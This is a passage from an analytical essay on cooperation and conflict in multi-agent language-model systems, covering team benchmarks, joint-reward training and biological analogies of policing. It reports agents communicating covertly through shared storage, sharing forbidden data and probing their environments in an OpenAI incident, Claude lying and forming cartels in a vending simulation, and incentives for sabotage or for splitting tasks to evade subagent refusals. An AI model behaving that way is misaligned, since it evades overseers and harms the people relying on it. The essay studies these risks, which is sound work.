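Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, using three families of models and five team designs, and gave each system the same number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debating agents 38.0%, and agents working on parallel subtasks 34.2%. With only 100 tokens, debating agents averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens. With more tokens, the single agent was the best system or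 statistically indistinguishable from it.

The guarantee assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. In practice, models often handle long contexts worse than short ones. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a model of a long job in which either one agent does every step or each agent does a few steps and leaves a summary for a fresh successor. They assume that the job succeeds only if every step does. Dividing it then pays when

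Σ g(cₜ) − Σ g(c′ₜ) > n × h

- cₜ is the amount of text that the single agent carries at step t, and c′ₜ is the amount that a fresh agent would carry at the same step.
- g(c) is −log(1 − ε(c)), where ε(c) is the chance that a step fails when the agent carries that much text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of success rates into addition.
- n is the number of handoffs, and h is the loss from each one, on the same logarithmic scale.

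The left side is the total harm from long contexts that fresh agents avoid, and the right side is the harm from handoffs. In Anchan and Sen's illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of failure is about 1% on the first transaction and 5% by the twenty-second, and each handoff loses about 2% of jobs. If a fresh agent takes over every five transactions, this relay succeeds on 85% of 10-transaction ledgers, compared with 84% for a single agent. At 20 transactions the success rates are 71% and 57%, and at 50 they are 41% and about 6%. But if each handoff loses nearly 10% of jobs, the relay does slightly worse than the single agent at 20 transactions.

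Anchan and Sen also ran a real ledger task. From their measurements, they predicted that a divided system would start to outperform an undivided one at 10 transactions. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the experiment does not confirm where the crossover occurs. It also used only one task and one model.

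How well someone divides the work may matter more than whether they divide it. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated team designs mostly did worse than asking one model several times and taking its most common answer, which often cost less than a tenth as much. But when an expert divided a task with a long context, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5.

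Competition may sometimes eliminate a collective instead of unifying it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams tended to lose to a single agent once that agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. If that threshold holds for later models, each improvement will make single agents the better choice for more short tasks, and any protection that came from agents disagreeing over those tasks will be lost. Longer jobs favor teams, but a relay of agents, each continuing its predecessor's work from a summary, needn't contain much disagreement either.

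### Disagreement that improves a decision

A group can also do badly because its members agree too soon. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the decisive facts are scattered among individual members. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, who discussed a case, such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted between two options. A group succeeded if most of its members chose the better option.

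Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and those running other models between 17% and 36%. Deciding by one coin toss for the whole group would have succeeded half the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, so the cases themselves were not hard. To succeed, members had to notice that their private facts mattered, and the others had to give those facts more weight than the apparent consensus.

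More unity in the form of better fact-sharing would have brought these groups closer to the single agent's performance, but a stronger tendency to agree would have made the wrong majority view even harder to overturn. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar problem, in which pressure to agree during debates suppressed correct minority views.

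Simply making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would make them more vulnerable to a liar. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agent could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody had warned it that any scout might be unreliable. A good group has to trust a member with unusual evidence but not one who is lying, even though either may contradict the rest.

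Disagreement also helps groups catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that teams in which agents or an orchestrator checked one another's reasoning made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. On financial analysis, where others could verify the figures, the reduction reached 31.4%. When agents worked in isolation and nothing checked their reasoning, they made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

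The teams that did this best still ended up in agreement. Contradictions made up a median of 2.3% of the agents' reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. This is only a correlation, and hard cases may produce both more contradictions and more failures. Still, it fits the idea that an objection helps if the group resolves it but hurts if the final answer still contains two incompatible claims.

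Extra agents can catch a mistake only if they don't all make it. Suppose each agent errs on 20% of cases, and half of that risk comes from errors that all the agents make together. In Anchan and Sen's model, adding agents can't reduce the chance that they all err below 10%. Mixing models might lower that limit, but Kim and colleagues found little benefit in a preliminary test on web research. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher. The mixed teams included weaker models, so the test doesn't show what happens when equally capable models with different weaknesses work together.

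### Poor coordination among agents with compatible aims

Failed teamwork can look like a conflict of aims even when every agent has the same goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven popular frameworks. Human experts developed a list of 14 types of failure from a smaller set of records, and a language model then used it to label the rest. The types fall into three groups: 44.2% of failures came from the design of the system, 32.3% from what the paper calls "inter-agent misalignment", and 23.5% from poor checking of the result.

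Misalignment here means that information did not flow properly between agents, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system has the wrong goals. In one example, two agents were trying to log in to a phone app. The agent responsible for the app knew that users had to log in with a phone number but did not tell its supervisor, which kept supplying an email address until the task failed. Failures that sound deliberate were rare. Withholding information accounted for less than 1% of all failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, while the most common failure, repeating steps already taken, accounted for 15.7%.

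The records come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these shares may not describe current systems. However, the coordination faults that Khatua and colleagues found in newer models look similar. They read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to wrong beliefs about the partner, 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication. The agents had compatible tasks and nothing to gain from letting each other down, so their broken promises don't suggest hidden motives the way a person's might.

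The repairs that worked also left the agents' goals unchanged. Cemri and colleagues improved one team's success by 9.4% by giving the agent playing the chief executive the final say. Adding a check of the finished program against the original request improved it by 15.6%. In Khatua and colleagues' experiments, pairs whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that plan early may differ in other ways, but planning takes little effort and an owner could easily require it.

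These studies can't show how much is lost when agents' aims conflict, because nearly all of them used agents with compatible aims. In the exceptions, such as Anthropic's experiment with three target programming languages, the agents could not have fully satisfied all their instructions however well they planned. The measured losses therefore give owners a strong reason to improve coordination, particularly for interdependent work, but a much weaker reason to give their agents one set of goals.

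The hidden-profile results also give owners a commercial reason to keep agents that speak up against a majority and to train the others to listen. The experiments did not test whether such agents would object to the group's goals as well as its factual claims.

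## Training agents on joint results

Developers who want more cooperative agents can train several together and score them on what the team achieves, instead of waiting for a good team to emerge from competing designs. Training changes the model itself, so the agents keep what they learn when they move to their next task, whereas a shared log or a good set of instructions helps only the team that has it.

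### From a team's score to each agent's behaviour

Training a team with reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Several agents work on a task together. Each sees only its own context, including any messages it receives.
2. A scoring rule grades the team's result, for example by running tests on the finished program.
3. The team attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the score of each attempt with the average.
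4. The algorithm adjusts the model or models. Whatever the agents wrote in better-than-average attempts becomes more likely, and whatever they wrote in worse attempts becomes less likely.

Suppose a team succeeds in two of eight attempts, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failed ones 0.25 below. The algorithm uses this difference, called the advantage, to set how strongly it reinforces or discourages what the agents did. Under a joint reward, every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage.

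Training agents on joint results can change how they treat each other. Suppose two agents share a job, and each can either work or shirk. An agent that works lowers its own payoff by 1 but produces 1.6, which the two agents split equally. If training scores each agent on its own payoff, working changes an agent's score by 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it learns to shirk. If training scores both agents on the team's total, working changes the score by 1.6 − 1 = +0.6, so the agent learns to work.

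Running both agents on the same model does not remove the problem if the training algorithm credits each instance's actions with only that instance's own payoff. An instance still earns 0.2 less by making an effort than by shirking, so training makes the shared model less likely to make an effort. Both instances end up shirking and earn nothing, although each would have earned 0.6 if both had made an effort. In this example, training both instances on their joint score removes the conflict.

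### Working out who contributed

A joint reward encourages agents to work toward the group's goal, but it is a poor measure of what each agent contributed. A subagent that worked carefully in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the one that caused the failure. Separating their contributions is called credit assignment.

Detecting the effect of one agent's effort on a team's score gets harder as the team grows. Suppose the score is the sum of the agents' contributions, and each contribution varies independently by the same amount. The training algorithm has to average out the variation from all the other agents, so the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to the size of the team. A team of 100 needs about 50 times as many attempts as a team of two.

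Longer tasks cause a similar problem, according to Zhang (2026), because each decision accounts for less of the final score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang's survey, covers 84 papers, benchmarks and systems. Most of the academic methods in it train on runs of up to about 100 steps, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports runs of up to 4,000 steps for its Kimi agents. Published experiments may therefore make credit assignment look easier than it is in large commercial teams.

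One result of poor credit assignment is free-riding, in which a subagent contributes almost nothing but gets the same credit as the rest. The shirking agent in the example above was scored on its own payoff and gained 0.2 by doing less, whereas a free-rider under a joint reward gains nothing from idleness and has no conflict of interest with its team. Its efforts may make too little difference to the score for training to reinforce them. If a capable teammate already solves most tasks, a beginner's clumsy attempts to help may even lower the score, so it learns to stay out of the way.

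An older remedy, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer helped to develop, is the difference reward. It compares the team's result with what the result would have been without a given agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Here G is the team's result and Dᵢ is the reward for agent i. Suppose three agents search a program and together find eight different flaws, numbered 1 to 8.

| Agent | Flaws it finds | Team's total without it | Difference reward |
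| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 to 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 7 and 8 | 8 | 0 |

A joint reward would give each of the three agents 8. The difference reward gives A credit for the four flaws that nobody else found, and gives B and C nothing, because every flaw they found was also found by a teammate. The difference reward also keeps the agents' interests aligned. The team's result without agent i does not depend on what agent i does, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's result.

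But this calculation makes B and C each look useless, even though the team would miss flaws 7 and 8 if both stopped searching that part of the program at the same time. The developer also has to estimate how the team would have done without each agent, which takes a lot of computation if it means rerunning a long task with each agent removed in turn. Zhang found only one method for language models that explicitly estimates what difference a single message made.

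Another approach credits each agent with its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds to the team over every order in which the team could have formed. In the example, this splits the credit for each flaw equally among the agents that found it, so A gets 5, B gets 2 and C gets 1. These shares add up to the team's total of 8 and look fairer, but they bring back a small conflict of interest that joint and difference rewards avoid. C could gain half a point by also reporting flaw 1, which A has already found. A would lose half a point, and the team would be no better off.

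Training may not always need such precision. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a method for training language-model agents on collective rewards, cites two earlier studies of teams in the video game StarCraft. In those studies, agents that shared one set of weights and learned only from the team reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate credit assignment. StarCraft benchmarks are much narrower than the work companies give language models, so these results do not show that simple joint rewards will be enough for that work.

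### Rewards for outdoing other agents

A developer could also score agents by comparing them with one another. In the two-agent example, suppose an agent can sabotage its teammate, which lowers its own result by 0.2 and the teammate's by 1. The table shows how each action changes an agent's score.

| What training rewards | Making an effort | Sabotaging the teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own payoff | −0.2 | −0.2 |
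| The team's total | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Own payoff minus the teammate's | −1.0 | +0.8 |

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff has no reason to work or do damage. Rewarding it for outscoring its teammate makes sabotage worthwhile, because the agent gets ahead whenever the teammate loses more than it does. This relative reward also penalises effort more heavily, since half of the benefit goes to the teammate.

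Anderson expects similar problems if developers reward language-model agents according to how much each seems to have contributed. Agents might claim credit for other agents' work or hide how they achieved something so that others can't copy it. For example, if training rewards the research agent with the best contribution, and the agents can see each other's code, each has a reason to make its own changes hard to follow. The bidding agents that Ying and colleagues studied misrepresented their abilities for a similar reason, though they received no further training.

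In competitive training, agents pursue rival projects from the start, such as running businesses that sell to the same customers. Anderson expects this to lead to conflict, attempts to gain power over other agents and exploitation of weaker ones. Some evidence for this comes from a simulated contest between vending businesses, in which Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training specific to business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. Experiments have not yet tested most of Anderson's other predictions about reward schemes.

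Adding another model to catch bad behaviour might not solve the problem. Anderson argues that as long as sabotage or false credit-claiming earns a higher score, training also favours versions that the second model fails to detect. A joint reward removes the incentive to harm teammates but creates other risks. He expects agents trained this way to become more willing to defer to other agents. Limits on tokens and turns may also push them towards terse messages that people find hard to read.

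### How developers train teams of language models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the clearest published account of how a company trains a commercial agent team. In its system, an orchestrator decides whether to create subagents, how many, and what each should do. Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their reports as part of the orchestrator's environment, much like web search results.

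Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. Credit is hard to assign, because the final answer can be right despite a subagent's mistake or wrong despite mostly good work. Training all the agents at once is also unstable, since each has to adapt to teammates that keep changing. To save computing power, the company first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

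The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself.
- r_finish rewards it when subagents complete their tasks. This stops it from creating many useless subagents just to collect the first bonus.
- r_perf is the quality of the final result.
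- λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses. Moonshot lowered both to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the result counted.

Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, measured in steps, but counted only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The team takes 53 steps in total, but only 31 count toward the limit. If the orchestrator divides the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps, the count falls to 19. Extra subagents help under this rule only if they shorten the longest part.

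Moonshot needed a bonus for creating subagents, which fits the evidence that a single agent is often hard to beat. Once the company had overcome the tendency to rely on a single agent, parallel work and accuracy both rose during training. It kept the method for its next model, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes teams of up to 300 subagents. But only the orchestrator in these teams learns from the joint result, so it learns to manage subagents while they learn nothing about each other.

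Other researchers have started to train the subagents too. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a main agent and its search subagents all run on one model, so training changes every role at once. The main agent learns from the quality of the final answer. A separate automated judge assesses each subagent's report, and this assessment limits how the team's result can affect that subagent.

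| Judge's verdict on the report | If the team does better than average | If the team does worse than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Reinforce | Do not discourage |
| Neutral | Reinforce | Discourage |
| Harmful | Do not reinforce | Discourage |

A subagent with a useful report therefore isn't penalized for its teammates' mistakes, and one with a harmful report isn't rewarded for their success. When the judge can't tell whether a report was useful or harmful, the subagent's reward depends on the joint result.

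*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) also updates one model in all its roles. A leader and an answering agent learn from the final outcome, while the searching agents learn from a teacher model's guidance on their own attempts. The teacher has already learned to search in a simpler set-up. This system scored 2.61 percentage points higher than a multi-agent baseline that also used reinforcement learning. The gain is modest, but it suggests that developers can train subagents jointly without relying on the team's score alone.

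*Avalon-M1* comes closest to a purely joint reward. Every agent learns from the same collective advantage and gets no individual credit. The agents also learn their roles and hierarchy instead of following fixed ones. The paper contrasts this reward with that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose developers added a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's outcome reward. It also cites Park and colleagues (2025), who found that language models trained together collaborate better than ones trained separately.

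| Method | What training updates | What the orchestrator learns from | What subagents learn from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kimi K2.5* | The orchestrator | Team result and two temporary bonuses | Nothing, because they are frozen |
| *From Delegation to Coordination* | One model in both roles | Team result | Team result, limited by a judge |
| *MultiAgent-OPD* | One model in three roles | Team result | A teacher's guidance |
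| *Avalon-M1* | Every agent | Team result | Team result |

Some developers reward cooperative acts instead of results. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has one model play every member of a team that needs to exchange information. Separate scores reward useful facts, useful requests and each agent's private answer, and each score affects only the relevant part of a message. At first the model may rarely ask useful questions, so the researchers add a few examples for it to imitate. This training could help with the hidden-profile problem, where groups fail because members don't share their facts or use one another's. It could also produce agents that share information out of habit, even when it doesn't help.

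All of these methods make agents work together better. But the methods vary, and many agents in jointly trained teams never learn directly from the joint result, so it is hard to say that joint training in general gives agents a common interest.

### Cooperation without the collaboration tool

Until August 2026, less was publicly known about American developers. Zhang's survey, which covers public information up to early May, found nothing showing whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their coding agents to coordinate. OpenAI then confirmed in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool. The tool lets a model start a small number of subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them.

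OpenAI found that agents had sometimes communicated during training even when the tool was switched off. Some agents had left notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began using the same storage to collaborate. In May 2026, for example, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI also gives an invented but typical example in which an agent writes its answer to one test question into a web address and asks for the answer to another.

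Such cases were rare, but training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI tracked it over one of the training runs behind the model that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

The agents almost certainly communicated, since they left messages and wrote about them in their reasoning. The trend is less certain, because OpenAI searched for these cases after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and its rates depend on how well the search recognised them. It gives the trend for only one run. Its graph of serious cases also uses an expanded scale, so a steep rise could still involve few agents.

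OpenAI believes that the behaviour arose because agents generalised from training with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. The evidence for this is weak, because the report does not compare the model with one that had the same training without the tool. Training could also plausibly have reinforced the exchange directly, since an agent that obtained an answer from another agent would score better on its own task. The report describes other shortcuts that became more common in this way, including looking up answers and probing the computer systems around a task, and neither requires training in teamwork. The model that carried out most of the attack had also trained during a period when agents were using an improvised message board, so it may have practised the behaviour directly.

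The flat overall rate of communication fits this alternative slightly better. If a general habit of collaboration had been spreading, agents should have communicated more often. If training rewarded useful exchanges, they might have communicated about as often but increasingly passed on things that helped them score. Both explanations could be partly right, since training with the tool may have made collaboration an obvious thing to try, and reinforcement may then have favoured the exchanges that improved scores.

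Anderson would find the behaviour less worrying if it came mainly from subagent training than if agents had learned it as a general strategy for getting better results. A developer can change one kind of training fairly easily, but a general strategy could return wherever cooperation improves results. To test which explanation is right, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, give only one of them practice with the collaboration tool, and then put both in an environment with shared storage but without the tool.

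### Learning from below

If direct reinforcement explains much of what OpenAI saw, its agents became more coordinated even though training scored each agent on its own task. Biologists have a similar puzzle about how cells first joined into organisms, because selection between groups can't act until suitable groups exist.

Watson, Levin and Buckley offer a possible answer in *Design for an Individual* (2022). They argue that a collective can become organised through learning from below, in which each part adjusts its relationships with others, without any selection between whole groups. The idea comes from neural networks. One simple learning rule, often called Hebbian learning, changes the connection between two units according to

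Δwᵢⱼ = η × sᵢ × sⱼ

- wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and Δwᵢⱼ is the change in it.
- sᵢ and sⱼ are the current states of the two units, each either +1 or −1.
- η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

The connection strengthens if the two units are in the same state, because the product of their states is positive, and weakens if they are in different states. The rule uses no information about how well the whole network is doing. Even so, a network that learns this way can store patterns, complete them from fragments and find good solutions to problems with many constraints. Watson, Levin and Buckley suggest that natural selection can organise the relationships between organisms in a similar way, even if the organisms are not related.

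Division of labour is of special interest because the best role for one member depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents have to write and test a program. Writing is useful if the other agent is testing, but wasteful if the other is writing too. An agent that does whichever job its partner isn't doing will be useful with any partner. Learning can favour this rule in individual agents, and the pair then divides the work without anyone assigning roles.

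This is still mostly a hypothesis. Tudge and colleagues (2016) showed in a model that natural selection can produce such flexibility, but only in pairs whose members had identical genes. Watson, Levin and Buckley acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it in larger networks under selection from below. The AI teams that learn their own roles are not a clear example either, because their developers reward the whole team. This was the case in *Avalon-M1* and in an earlier experiment it cites, in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to divide the labour.

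OpenAI's agents come closer to the biological theory. With the collaboration tool switched off, no team score encouraged them to exchange notes, but a note that led to an answer could still make both writing and reading notes more likely in future. However, reinforcement learning relies on a score, unlike Hebbian learning, and when many agents in training run on one model, a trick that works for a few can become available to all. These are important differences. An agent also gives up very little by sharing an answer, so the case provides no evidence on whether learning from below can produce sacrifice.

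*Design for an Individual* also discusses an idea that fits OpenAI's own explanation. Black and colleagues (2020) proposed that an outside structure, which they call an ecological scaffold, can hold a group together until its members evolve ways of doing so themselves. For instance, microbes that grow in mats around reed stems could evolve traits that keep them in groups even without the reeds. If OpenAI is right, its collaboration tool was such a scaffold, and the agents' cooperation outlasted it. But Watson, Levin and Buckley point out that members might instead evolve to leave the group.

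Developers have a reason not to rely on individual rewards to prevent agents from coordinating. Agents that can reach each other and benefit from doing so may learn to coordinate even though nobody rewards them as a team.

### Common goals or cooperative habits

A joint reward gives agents a common interest only during training. After deployment, usually nobody scores them, and they act on what they learned. An agent that did well in a jointly trained team might have learned to want the team to succeed, to follow the orchestrator, to share information by habit, or to seek a high score for itself, which in training was the same as the team's score. All of these can lead to the same behaviour in training, so nobody can tell from the score alone which one an agent has learned.

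An agent that wants its team to succeed, one that shares out of habit and one that seeks only its own score will behave differently once circumstances change. Suppose each knows that a teammate will misuse a piece of information and spoil the project. The first should withhold the information, the second would pass it on, and the third might trade it for something useful. The exchanges that OpenAI describes look most like trade or habit, because each agent had its own task and wanted help with it. The agents coordinated, but they could have done so without a shared goal.

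Agents that gave up their own tasks for the group's would be stronger evidence of a common goal. Anderson considers whether agents will do this an important open question, and says OpenAI believes that subagent training played a large part in making its agents defer to others. Such evidence would still be inconclusive, since an agent could give up its task out of obedience. Researchers could learn more from tests in which following a teammate's request makes the team's result worse, because an agent that wanted the team to succeed would refuse, while an obedient one would comply.

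However, cooperative habits may harm safety as much as common goals do, because they too can keep agents from refusing or reporting a harmful plan. Under a pure joint reward, an agent that stops its team lowers every member's score, unless the scoring rule counts a justified objection as a success. The judge in *From Delegation to Coordination* could have a similar effect. If it classed a refusal as a harmful report, training would never reinforce the refusal and would discourage it whenever the team did badly. A developer could instead instruct the judge to class justified refusals as helpful, so that training would not discourage them even when the team failed.

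Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot does, leaves their willingness to refuse unchanged but does not guarantee that they will refuse. The orchestrator's reward depends on the final result and, early in training, on subagents completing their tasks. If refusals interfere with either, the orchestrator can increase its reward by dividing or describing the work so that no subagent refuses. The GTG-1002 hackers did this deliberately. No published evidence shows that an orchestrator has learned to do it through training, but a developer who checked only the subagents would be unlikely to notice if one had.

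Zhang's survey also found no method that trains a team to respond when a person intervenes during a task, and none that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Agents can therefore get a lot of practice working together without ever practicing stopping together when someone tells them to.

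## Shared origin and policing: two ways to remove conflict

Conflict has also faded in groups that nobody trained. The cells of an animal cooperate because they descend from one cell and have almost identical genes. Honeybee workers are less closely related, and they cooperate partly because they destroy eggs laid by other workers. A shared origin can align members' interests, whereas policing stops members from gaining at the group's expense without changing their interests. AI collectives have versions of both, since many agents are copies of one model and developers use permissions, reviewers and monitors to control what agents do to each other.

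### Competition for a shared resource

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an animal that gives up offspring of its own to help another. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so if

rb > c

- b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has because of the help.
- c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up.
- r is their relatedness, which is how much more likely they are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random.

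Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours any help that gains the recipient more offspring than the helper loses.

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, applied similar reasoning to a group that lives off a shared resource, such as a pasture. As Frank (2009) sets it out in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, a member's success is

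w = (zᵢ / z) × (1 − z)

- zᵢ is how hard member i competes with its neighbours, from 0 to 1, and z is the average for the group.
- zᵢ / z is the member's share of the resource.
- 1 − z is what remains of the resource after competition has damaged it.

A member that competes harder gets a larger share of a smaller total. To find the level at which nobody gains by changing, suppose the whole population competes at level z* and one member deviates from it by a small amount x. Its groupmates resemble it to some degree, so the group's average shifts by rx. The member's success is then

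w = (z* + x) / (z* + rx) × (1 − z* − rx)

At the stable level, a tiny deviation makes no difference to w. The deviating member's own effort raises its success at a proportional rate of 1/z*. The similar effort of its groupmates lowers it at a rate of r/z*, and the damage to the resource lowers it at a rate of r/(1 − z*). These balance when

(1 − r)/z* = r/(1 − z*), which gives z* = 1 − r

A group at this level keeps a fraction r of its potential output. Frank counts each member as part of its own group, so four unrelated animals have an r of 0.25 and keep a quarter of their potential output. Four full siblings have an r of 0.625 and keep five eighths.

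In this model r measures how similarly the members of a group behave, whatever the reason. Shared genes are the usual reason in biology, but Frank points out that members may also choose similar partners, or some outside force may make them alike. He separates this similarity from the case in which one individual values another's success. That case leads to an inequality of the same form as Hamilton's rule, but he warns that the resemblance is misleading. Copies of an AI model, for example, can behave almost identically without valuing one another's success.

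### When policing pays

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how groups could suppress competition between their members. In his model each member can spend some of its resources on policing. Leaving out an optional cost of competing, the version in Frank (2003), *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, is

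w = (1 − caᵢ) × [a + (1 − a)zᵢ/z] × [1 − (1 − a)z]

- aᵢ is how much member i invests in policing, a is the group's average, and c is the cost per unit.
- The first factor is what the member has left after paying for its policing.
- The second is its share of the resource. Policing ensures that a fraction a is divided equally, and members compete for the rest.
- The third is what remains of the resource, given that only a fraction 1 − a of the competition takes place.

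In a group without policing, each member's success is r and z is 1 − r. A member that starts to police loses success at a rate of c × r. It gains at a rate of r × (1 − r), because its group's average policing rises by r for each unit it invests and each unit of average policing saves z of the resource. Policing therefore spreads if

r < 1 − c

This condition is easier to satisfy when relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they have less to gain from policing, while distantly related members lose so much to competition that policing benefits them even when it uses a lot of resources. The table shows the model's predictions for c = 0.5.

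| Group | r | Policing (a) | Tendency to compete (z) | Output kept | Success after paying for policing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distantly related, before policing evolves | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Distantly related, after policing evolves | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Closely related | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.60 |

Policing doubles the output of the distantly related group, but it also doubles its members' tendency to compete. Because policing blocks most of their competition, they lose little by trying harder. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, the group's members would compete hard enough to destroy the whole resource. The effect is weaker, and can reverse, if competing in itself harms the competitor.

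A policed group can thus look as peaceful as a group of clones while the potential conflict inside it grows. Policing also tends to become concentrated among a few members. Frank (1996) showed that small differences in strength are enough to make the stronger members do most of the policing and the weaker ones stop altogether, because the same effort uses a smaller share of a strong member's resources.

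### How organisms suppress conflict

Most animals begin life as a single cell. This bottleneck makes all the cells of the body clones, apart from new mutations, and also removes mutants that cheat. Howe, Rink and colleagues explain in *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) that an animal grown from an uncooperative cell consists entirely of uncooperative cells, so it competes poorly with other animals. Groups that form when separate cells come together lack this protection. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, the cells that gather have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet some lineages still avoid the sterile stalk and form more than their share of the spores.

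However, a group can last a long time without a bottleneck. For decades, some laboratory flatworm strains have reproduced only by splitting in two. Howe and colleagues report that these worms seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually, despite the greater potential for conflict between their cells.

Fair meiosis removes conflict without requiring the parties to be similar. Animals have paired chromosomes, one from each parent, and when they make eggs or sperm, each member of a pair normally has an equal chance of being passed on. A chromosome cannot gain by competing with its partner, so it leaves more copies only if the whole animal has more offspring. Frank calls this a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know their own place in society.

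Early in development, many animals also separate the germ line, the cells that will become eggs or sperm, from the rest of the body. However fast a liver cell then divides, its descendants die with the animal, so it can pass on its genes only by helping the related cells in the germ line. *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* (Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky, 2008) models another route to the same separation, in which members that exploit the group leave to found new groups. They stop using up the group's resources and take over its reproduction.

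Honeybees show policing in its most literal form. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. On the scale that Frank uses, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and its relatedness to another worker's sons is

1/4 + 1/(2n)

where n is the effective number of males that the queen mated with. If she mated once, the figure is 3/4, and workers do better genetically if their sisters' sons survive. If she mated ten times, it falls to 0.30, and they do better by removing their sisters' eggs and leaving the queen's. The balance tips at two mates, and honeybee queens have many more.

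In early experiments, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs, but also about half of the queen's. Researchers had moved those eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In the study behind the dataset *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, researchers left the queen's eggs in place and watched them for two days of the three-day egg stage. Workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. Within three days the queen had replaced 85% of the eggs lost from male cells and 61% of those lost from worker cells, so the mistakes did the colony little harm.

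Policing also seems to deter workers from laying eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee with several species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing killed more of the worker-laid eggs. They concluded that much of the workers' apparent altruism is enforced. The comparison can't prove that policing caused the restraint, but it fits the idea that laying an egg is a waste if another worker will eat it.

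Biologists have disputed how much relatedness explains policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) contrasts the relatedness explanation with the idea that workers police each other because worker reproduction makes the colony less productive. That year, researchers in Lausanne compared 50 species and found no link between policing and the queen's number of mates, but a later comparison of 90 species did find one. Colonies reared workers' sons 100 times less often where queens had several mates, according to *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006). The productivity explanation matters more for AI collectives, whose owners would want to stop conflict that lowered productivity whether or not the agents had anything resembling relatedness.

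### Why conflict returns as a group grows

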